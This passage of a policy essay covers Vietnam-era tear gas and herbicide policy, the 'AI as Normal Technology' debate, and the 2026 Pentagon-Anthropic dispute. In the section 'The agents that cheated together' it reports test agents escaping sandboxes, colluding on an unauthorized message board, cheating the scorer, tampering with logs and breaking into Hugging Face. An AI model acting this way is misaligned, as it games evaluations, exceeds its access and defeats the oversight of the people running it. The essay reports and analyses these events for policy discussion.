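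Kennedy allowed a crop trial that October. With both defoliation and crop destruction, Washington first approved a trial, then individual missions, and finally let officials in Saigon decide. Forrestal told Kennedy in *Chemical Defoliation and Crop Destruction* that these officials already had "blanket authority" over defoliation, and that the State Department and the Joint Chiefs wanted the same for crops. The officials in Saigon got that authority in 1964. According to Pentagon figures reported in The New York Review of Books, aircraft sprayed about as many acres in 1967 as in the previous five years combined. Spraying peaked in 1968 and totaled almost 77 million liters from 1961 to 1971.

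Nobody established how much this helped. Skeptics pointed out that bare trunks and branches could still hide an ambush, and that a clear view helps the attacker as well as the defender. Commanders kept asking for herbicides even though the trials were inconclusive. According to *Norms, Military Utility, and the Use/Non-use of Weapons*, the burden of proof in practice fell on people who doubted the value of spraying.

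### From riots to air raids

In 1964 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, drew up plans to use CS, a powerful tear gas, in combat. The Pacific command suggested that South Vietnam use it on rioters first. The South Vietnamese government could then say that it used this harmless weapon on its own people, so using it on the enemy "cannot be considered immoral." Police in many countries did use tear gas, but these officers were proposing a police use partly to help justify using the gas in combat.

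That December, aircraft dropped CS grenades during two attempts to rescue American prisoners, but neither rescue party met the enemy. In March 1965, press reports of the gas use caused an uproar in the United States and abroad. Time's *The Great Gas Flap* reports that McNamara produced a commercial catalogue to show that any government could buy these gases. Rusk told reporters, "We are not embarking upon gas warfare in Viet Nam," and said he expected the military to use gas only in riot control or similar situations.

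In private Rusk was less definite. Carl Rowan, who had succeeded Murrow, urged him to promise that there would be no military use, and complained that the government could not persuade people to accept anything called gas. According to a State Department record of their telephone call, Rusk refused to make "a flat commitment that closes the door in the future."

American forces stopped using tear gas for about five months. On September 5, a Marine battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Leon Utter, used CS without authorization to clear a tunnel that he believed held women and children as well as Viet Cong. About 400 people came out, 17 of them armed, and no civilian was hurt. A board of inquiry cleared the action, and newspapers stressed how humane it was. In November the Pentagon confirmed Westmoreland's authority to use tear gas, and in December he allowed "unrestricted use" at the discretion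 of the senior commander in each place.

CS purchases for Southeast Asia rose from 253,000 pounds in fiscal year 1965 to about 6 million in fiscal year 1969. The total from 1964 on was about 13.7 million pounds, roughly half the weight of all the tear and irritant gases used by both sides in the First World War. In *The Use of CS in Viet Nam*, the biologist Matthew Meselson (1969) calculated that the finely powdered forms alone could have covered 80,000 square miles, more than the area of South Vietnam. He based this figure on purchases and the most efficient method of spreading the powder, so it indicates the scale of the program, not the area American forces actually covered.

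Most of the powder was used to make places unusable. Helicopters dropped it in 55-gallon drums on base camps and trails, and soldiers scattered it in tunnels, where the most persistent form stayed effective for weeks. Aircraft also dropped CS to drive enemy soldiers out of their shelters just before bombs or shells arrived. In one such attack, on the Bon Son Plain in May 1967, 74 enemy soldiers died, and a captured lieutenant said the gas had made his men leave their positions.

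*The Military Value and Political Implications* describes CS as a normal weapon by this time, under the same constraints as any other. The policy of 1953 had tried to give nuclear weapons the same status. Cases like Utter's were rare, partly because villagers usually left before a battle began. American and South Vietnamese forces seem to have killed civilians mostly with bombs and artillery, which tear gas could seldom replace. In 1969 the staff of the National Security Council acknowledged that the uses of tear gas had "escalated beyond the original published justification."

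### The case for "no gas"

Scientists petitioned Johnson in September 1966, warning of "a dangerous precedent." *The Military Value and Political Implications* gives the fullest version of their argument. It accepts that CS tear gas was useful and its effects usually brief, but warns about how other armies would respond. A country facing tear gas would buy masks and train its soldiers to fight in gas. Because masks make tear gas nearly useless, the side that relied on it would be tempted to try a chemical that burns the skin, and from there it is only a few steps to mustard gas.

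The paper also makes Schelling's argument about focal points. In war, enemies can most easily agree on "no gas," and each exception makes the agreement harder to keep. Armies would have to agree on which chemicals were mild enough to allow, and in what amounts, while chemists kept inventing new ones.

Some officials thought they had found an equally clear line. George Aldrich, who was in the government at the time, recalled the idea that limiting American forces to the gases democratic governments used on their own rioters would be a "built-in restraint" against dangerous ones. The idea was reasonable, and it did help keep lethal gas out of the war. But it limited only the type of chemical, not the amount or what the Army did to people after the gas had driven them into the open.

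### How governments redrew the line

By 1969 Nixon's government was reviewing its policy on chemical and biological weapons. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped the two programs together, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. One draft decision, *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), would have required presidential approval to use tear gas for anything other than genuine riot control and base security. The president would have had to authorize it for a particular theater of war and approve the kinds of situation in which it could be used.

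On November 25 Nixon renounced biological warfare, repeated that the United States would not use lethal chemicals first, and promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. He said nothing about tear gas. The next month the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the Protocol covered all chemicals used in war against people, animals or plants. Australia and Portugal joined the United States in voting no. But 36 countries abstained, including most members of NATO, so Washington could still say the question was open.

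The comparison with farming failed first. In 1969 a study linked a component of Agent Orange, one of the main herbicides, to birth defects in mice. That autumn the Pentagon restricted Agent Orange to remote areas. In April 1970, when federal agencies limited the component's use in the United States, the Pentagon suspended Agent Orange in Vietnam over the military's protests. Officials had justified the spraying by pointing to American farms, so the limits at home weakened their case. They had also defined chemical warfare as injuring people, and by that definition a herbicide that harmed people would be a chemical weapon.

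That December the White House announced that it would phase out herbicides. In the State Department's *The Geneva Protocol* (1971), Secretary of State William Rogers urged Nixon to stop all herbicide use at once instead, to help win the Senate's consent to the treaty.

The United States ratified the Protocol in 1975. The Trench's *‘Tear-gas’* explains that President Gerald Ford issued Executive Order 11850 alongside ratification. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, renounces the first use of herbicides in war, except to control vegetation in and immediately around American bases. It also renounces the first use of riot control agents except "in defensive military modes to save lives," such as rescuing downed aircrews or protecting civilians whom an enemy is using as a screen. The president has to approve any use in advance. The order put tear gas back under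 the rule that had applied before 1960.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, promise not to use riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare," though their police may still use them. This rule contradicts the main step in the American argument, that a gas police use on rioters may also be used on enemy soldiers. The United States joined but kept some of its old position. A 2006 U.S. law declares that riot control agents "are not chemical weapons" and that the president may authorize them in war for the defensive purposes in Ford's order.

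### Why the argument went further here

Tear gas and weed killer had real civilian uses, which Project Plowshare tried and failed to establish for nuclear explosives. They were also much less deadly. The dose of CS tear gas that does serious lasting harm is thousands of times the dose that disables someone. People associated atomic shells with the hydrogen bomb, but they could associate tear gas with policing as easily as with the gas attacks of the First World War.

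It also mattered who could authorize the use of gas. When the story broke in 1965, Johnson's press secretary said that area commanders had held this authority for years and that such decisions did not go to the president for approval. Senator Mansfield, who had attacked the bullet doctrine ten years earlier, wrote that it was "beyond my comprehension" how any responsible official could fail to ask. No press secretary could have given that explanation for a nuclear shell. The Army had also bought 367,000 pounds of CS for the region in fiscal year 1964, almost two years before it had general approval to use CS for anything but riots.

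There was also no single moment when the United States clearly began chemical warfare. Tear gas was used first in riots, then in rescues, then in tunnels, and then to prepare areas for bombing. Each use served as a precedent for the next. By contrast, the first nuclear explosion in the war, however small, would have been news everywhere within hours.

*Norms, Military Utility, and the Use/Non-use of Weapons* offers a simpler explanation: officials used these chemicals because they thought them useful in Vietnam, and didn't use nuclear weapons or lethal gas because they thought them not useful there. Officials usually reasoned this way, and treated other people's moral objections as a problem that good publicity could reduce. But usefulness cannot explain the change since Korea, where enemy troops were also dug in and tear gas was available, yet officials always refused permission to use it.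 Fear of a gas war with better-equipped opponents may be part of the reason. The 1960 reclassification probably also contributed, because commanders no longer had to persuade a president.

### What happened to the ban on lethal gas

The objectors' worst prediction did not come true in Vietnam. The Viet Cong and North Vietnamese fired captured CS tear gas at their opponents, including eight mortar rounds at Hue in February 1968, but neither side went on to use lethal gas. The objectors had pointed out that tear gas came first in every war where armies later used lethal gas, including the First World War, Ethiopia and Yemen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the list leaves out wars like Vietnam, where armies used tear gas and lethal gas did not follow.

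American policy on lethal gas did not loosen either. Nixon extended the promise of no first use to chemicals that only incapacitate. The dispute over tear gas may even have strengthened the wider ban, because American officials kept affirming their firm support for the ban when they defended their exception to it.

The clearest damage was diplomatic. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, made many gas attacks in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, and the United States did not try to pressure it publicly. Washington had other reasons for staying quiet, but *The Military Value and Political Implications* calls the use of chemicals in Vietnam "a potent influence." Washington was explaining why its own gas did not count, so it was badly placed to lead a protest against Egypt.

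## The case that AI is a normal technology, and the case against

American officials could call tear gas ordinary because police already used it. AI is even easier to call ordinary because it has far more everyday uses. The best-known argument for doing so is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

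"AI as Normal Technology" uses the word "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, although both transformed how people live. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species, "a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity." It argues that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. American officials called nuclear weapons ordinary in the same three senses, usually without distinguishing them. Distinguishing them helps because the description of AI could be right even if the prediction is wrong.

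Their conclusion is also more modest than the usual continuity argument. They think familiar kinds of rules will work, but that governments will need more of them. When new and highly consequential uses of AI appear, they write, "we can and must regulate them." They worry about inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, and suggest taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts.

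The label makes all this easy to miss. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, predicted that people would misread the phrase and that it could become a slogan. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter is now also called AI as Normal Technology. In a guide they wrote for it later in 2025, they denied telling people there was nothing to see and said the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology."

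### Why they expect slow change

Much of their case is about how long a new technology takes to change society. Researchers invent a method, such as a language model, and companies build products with it. People then learn to use the products, and eventually organizations, laws and customs adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, list separate speed limits for each stage, and a breakthrough in the laboratory removes only the first.

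"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electric factory as its main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting the disease from the treatment. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be slow to buy new tools.

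Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam differs from lawyers' daily work. The legal tasks that would matter most to automate, such as preparing a filing, are the hardest to test because they have no single right answer.

If AI is a normal technology, even a sudden jump in what it can do will change the world gradually, and governments will have time to respond.

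### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role for two approaches that discussions of AI safety often focus on: giving a system the right values, and having a person approve everything it does. A person who has to approve every action tends to approve actions without checking them, or loses out to a competitor who skips the step.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from older kinds of engineering. An operator can give an AI system access only to the files and tools it needs, watch for unusual behavior and make its actions reversible. Circuit breakers can stop it automatically when it crosses a limit, as they stop trading on stock markets. They expect more and more human work to consist of this sort of supervision.

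"AI as Normal Technology" makes a similar argument about criminals who use AI. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so training a model to refuse suspicious requests will either block honest users or let determined criminals through. Email filters and browser warnings work better, and they also work against scams written without AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" considers catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended, the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It argues that nobody will trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at minor ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. One objection is that an AI might behave well only until it had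 enough power to stop pretending. The paper calls deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one," and points out that developers already test for it.

Their analysis explicitly leaves out military AI, which matters for any comparison with nuclear weapons and for the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who may have powerful AI. Examples are licenses to build advanced models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that enforcement would have to become ever harsher because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. They also argue that restriction would leave the world dependent on a few models, and a flaw in one would affect every product built on it.

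"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. The measures include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and more research on risks.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the economy but not of the dangers. He argued that AI develops abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including bans on selling some products. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They argue that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger its justification needs to be. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who did not cause those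 harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. That is a reasonable default for most products, since governments that restricted every invention on suspicion would prevent much good. The paper gives the example of encryption software, which the US government once tried to restrict and which later made online banking possible. But the default works badly if the first clear evidence of harm is a disaster.

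Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI, so their argument about slow change gives little reassurance about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Against these threats, they argue instead that defenders can use the same tools and often have an advantage. Programs that search software for flaws have far outperformed unaided humans for years, and although anyone could download them, they mainly helped defenders.

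They do not expect this transition to be smooth, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also concede that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, which is a serious problem for their proposal. They estimate that restricting access helps for a few months at most, until similar abilities become widely available. But those few months may do more good than a resilience program that Congress never funds.

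### The "just software" claim

A cruder argument is that AI is just software, so the rules for software are enough. It resembles the argument that an atomic shell is just a bigger explosive. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, agrees that AI is just software but treats this as a reason for caution.

Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, writes that "machine learning is still a way of programming computers." The computer adjusts a vast number of numerical values until its outputs fit a set of examples, whereas in conventional programming people write the instructions. The machines are not much different from older computers, and nuclear forces use computers everywhere, so AI could in principle be used anywhere in them.

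But people can, at least in principle, trace a conventional program from input to output. In an advanced machine learning system, the rules are encoded in numbers, and in general nobody can read them. So even if AI is software, one of the usual ways of checking software does not work on it. The old warnings about computers still apply too, including that bad data produces bad results.

Lin gives the example of a false alarm in November 1979, set off when someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI system that judged only that data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Somebody had to look beyond the data to see the mistake. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision is not enough if everything that person knows comes from the AI system.

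Lin therefore recommends using AI in nuclear forces where mistakes would do little harm, people have time to check the output, and there is a right answer to check it against. By these standards, predicting which missile parts will soon fail is a good use, and recommending what to do in a crisis is a bad one. He doubts that countries could verify a treaty limiting military AI, so he relies on each country to restrain itself.

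The continuity argument can thus support restraint. Programmers have decades of experience with software that fails in surprising ways, so anyone who sees AI as more of the same has good reason to keep it away from warheads. Lin's criteria, however, apply to one use at a time, and the 1955 exercise over West Germany showed how decisions that seem acceptable separately can add up to a disaster. He partly addresses this by insisting that governments consider AI together with the forces it serves. For example, a false warning is less dangerous to a country whose missiles can survive an attack and do not have to be launched at once.

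### Cautious hospitals and hurried doctors

The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the writer Scott Alexander and his co-authors. It was published by the AI Futures Project, their group, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about transparency rules, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and call the two "maybe 75% allies."

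Alexander and his co-authors think the essay focuses on the wrong adopters. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a budget and training sessions, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They also point to Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after a badly tested update. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people went on using it.

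Narayanan and Kapoor replied that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. They cited a survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

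The two figures for doctors are so far apart that the surveys must have measured different things. Both are also old. Data on the wider economy give Narayanan and Kapoor better support. Thompson, who rejects their view of the dangers, agreed in 2026 that AI was affecting jobs slowly, as Kapoor and Narayanan report. Economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But these figures would probably look much the same in the early months of a rapid change.

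Programming is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Their original essay said that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems but seemed to have only a modest effect on real software engineering. Alexander and his co-authors answered that 62 percent of programmers in one survey already used AI to help them code, and that Microsoft's chief executive said AI was writing 30 percent of the company's code. These figures measure how much people use AI, not how much more they get done with it. Alexander and his co-authors mention a study in which AI slowed programmers down, and argue that if an unhelpful tool can spread this fast, a helpful one will spread faster.

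Slow change in most industries would not refute their scenario, because the adopters that matter most in it are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company faces little regulation and knows its own models better than anyone, so it avoids many of the usual delays. They also complain that an argument against arms races is incomplete if it leaves out the military.

### AI that helps to build AI

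The main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems then improve it further. In 2025 Alexander and his co-authors expected this loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that make today's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to be automated gradually. They have also argued that faster research would not change much, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system itself. For example, a system that could redesign itself would still need permission to run a clinical trial. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds court cases, legacy computer systems and political resistance as obstacles that better models would still face.

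Alexander's group agrees that the change will be gradual, with no sudden jump, but argues that it could still be too fast for anyone to adapt. They point out that the face of Mount Everest is gradual in the same sense. They also doubt that the external limits would hold, since very capable AI could help its owners persuade officials to relax bureaucratic rules.

People at AI companies increasingly take seriously the idea that AI research could be automated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that he had reluctantly come to believe this would soon happen from end to end, and *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) sets out his evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from writing all their own code to using agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and can write entire files. It warns that full self-improvement might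 increase the risk of losing control. AI companies have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful, so outside checks on their claims are valuable.

In May, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI fully automated it.

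This criticism does not establish how fast research is speeding up. METR's earlier work showed that it is hard to get accurate answers from surveys of this kind, so people may honestly misjudge how much AI helps them.

Even a large speed-up in AI research would not prove that a runaway loop is coming, because the argument from Alexander's group also requires the gains to build on one another. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs and making AI research easier in many ways, but argues that self-improvement will not lead to a fast takeoff.

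Narayanan and Kapoor are slightly inconsistent about self-improving AI. In the main text of their guide, they say their thesis holds even if AI improves itself, but in a footnote they admit they are more likely to be wrong if this happens. The footnote seems right, because if the time between generations of models keeps shrinking, institutions will have to deal with each new set of abilities before they have adjusted to the last, even if each set spreads slowly.

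### The agents that cheated together

The best evidence so far about control comes from an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026, while the company was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what happened, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

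OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that nobody had authorized. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they found a way to cheat on every problem in the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

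OpenAI said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At least one agent refused to take part and called another agent's activity malicious, according to a copy of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

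Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call much of this a failure of ordinary security. The sandboxes leaked, and better isolation and monitoring are what they recommend. The agents were trying to score well on a test, which is a familiar kind of misbehavior and very different from trying to take over the world.

But the incident poses two problems for their account. They say that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but these agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. They also expect an AI system to reveal its faults in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones. The usual reasoning about trial and error assumes that the trials themselves are harmless, but this test, which was supposed to be a safe place for faults to appear, led to an attack on an outside company.

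The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, much as investigators study plane crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably support this, since they also want more evidence about failures.

Alexander and his co-authors had warned in 2025 that ordinary security might not be enough. A good password protects people from common criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence services don't rely on computer security alone and try hard to make sure their own employees are loyal. By analogy, developers who expect very capable AI should work on its goals as well as on containing it. Alexander and his co-authors also imagined AI systems on opposing sides making a deal with each other instead of guarding their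 owners. The agents on the message board did nothing so ambitious, but they cooperated against the rules of the people running them, which makes it riskier to use one AI system to watch another.

### Treating an uncertain risk as a small one

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and better measurements settled the question. They consider the risk of nuclear war different because more research can do little to resolve it. They conclude that governments should study speculative risks but not restrict people's freedom based on made-up probabilities.

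Alexander's group objects that forecasters also disagree wildly about nuclear war, so the distinction fails. They recall that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a Covid pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof meant acting too late. They think Narayanan and Kapoor in effect treat a very uncertain danger as if it were known to be small.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend preparing for shocks of all kinds. But the asteroid example weakens their argument, because astronomers had years before a possible impact and could wait for better measurements. Whether governments can wait for better evidence about AI depends on how fast it develops, and the two sides disagree about that.

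### What would favor each view

Both sides have said enough about the future for events to count for or against them.

| Question | Would favor the normal view | Would favor the abnormal view |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The speed-up levels off as other limits take over | Each doubling of the pace comes sooner than the last |
| Skilled work | High test scores keep failing to translate into reliable work | Firms hand over whole jobs without reorganizing first |
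| Economy | Productivity rises over decades, one industry at a time | Productivity jumps in many industries within a few years |
| Control | Better security makes incidents rarer as models improve | Incidents get worse despite better security |
| Cyberattacks | Defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers use them | Attackers keep the advantage for years |

So far the economic evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor, while the Hugging Face break-in supports their critics on control. Both findings can hold because AI can transform a few laboratories while most offices change slowly. In that case, calling AI normal would be roughly accurate for the economy but would poorly describe the companies where the greatest dangers are likely to appear first.

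Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The first prediction is fairly easy to test by comparing AI with teams of expert forecasters. The second is harder to test because they do not count small sacrifices, such as giving a small bonus to charity. AI would refute it by regularly persuading people to hand over their savings, but not by outperforming professional fundraisers.

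Confirming that AI is spreading like electricity would take decades, but a runaway loop in AI research could become obvious within months. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. That is sensible for most policies, since a legislature can repeal a subsidy or tighten a rule. Changing course is harder with open models, because nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

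## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis. In 2026 the US military told its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use," a contract term that makes existing law the only limit on how the military may use a model. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, and the government tried to cut the company off from defense work.

### The January memorandum

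Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the policy on January 9 in an AI strategy (2026) for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. AI companies often have usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. Hegseth wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

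The clause takes up two sentences of a six-page memorandum that is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how well a model does what people intend.

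### What Anthropic would not allow

Most of what is public about Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic was already a military supplier. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, its main model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

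By January 2026, the military's version of Anthropic's usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. These prohibitions were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

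In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for the Pentagon's three million personnel. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company excluded autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He said that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Limiting a product's use because of its reliability would be unremarkable in most industries. A manufacturer can rate a crane for ten tons without claiming authority over the building site. The objection would also lapse if models became reliable enough.

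Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address." Officials might be legally allowed to look at many kinds of records about a person, but until recently the labor of reading and connecting those records limited how many people they could follow. A model can do that labor for millions of people. Some surveillance may therefore be lawful only because no legislator imagined that anyone could do it, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent that surveillance.

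### Why the Pentagon objected

The Pentagon's case was mainly about who should decide how the military uses AI. Armies do not normally ask a manufacturer how they may use its equipment. A supplier cannot foresee every situation, so a restriction that seems reasonable in an office will sometimes need an exception in the field. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. William Miller had made the same objection in 1964 to commanders having to phone President Johnson. The objection is stronger when the person they have to phone works for a private company.

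Another argument for the demand is that elected officials should decide which uses of AI to forbid, rather than Anthropic, which nobody elected. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a use of AI. On this view, Congress should update the surveillance laws if they are out of date. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, adds the practical worry that commanders cannot be sure what capabilities they have if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses.

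These are good reasons for the military to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons to punish a company that declines to sell on the military's terms. Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but instead, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, it invoked a law it had rarely used.

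### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic official's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

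If the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later observed that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do." The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic,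 even business unrelated to defense.

The formal designation followed on March 3, based on a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said they were "very close here." That is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage American forces.

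### Rival suppliers and the June memorandum

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater." Amodei was criticizing a direct competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's safeguards work. A safety layer also poses a problem for the Pentagon, because a supplier can accept "any lawful use" in the contract and still build a model that refuses some requests. A refusal in the middle of an operation is worse for a commander than a restriction known in advance.

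Some employees of other suppliers raised Anthropic's concerns, though Hegseth had said that the suppliers never did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from people at OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities.

Trump broadened the policy to cover the intelligence agencies as well as the military in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which he signed on June 5 (June 6 in some accounts). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that agencies should buy from several vendors and make sure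 their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable."

The memorandum also forbids unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Miami Herald. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts these limits with Trump's earlier directives, which had avoided such restrictions. But *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties.

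The critics have the better argument on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the law and Amodei was worried about lawful surveillance. Trump conceded more in the order on weapons. By asking for an updated directive, he accepted that autonomous weapons need their own policy, whatever the new version permits.

### Two courts, two answers

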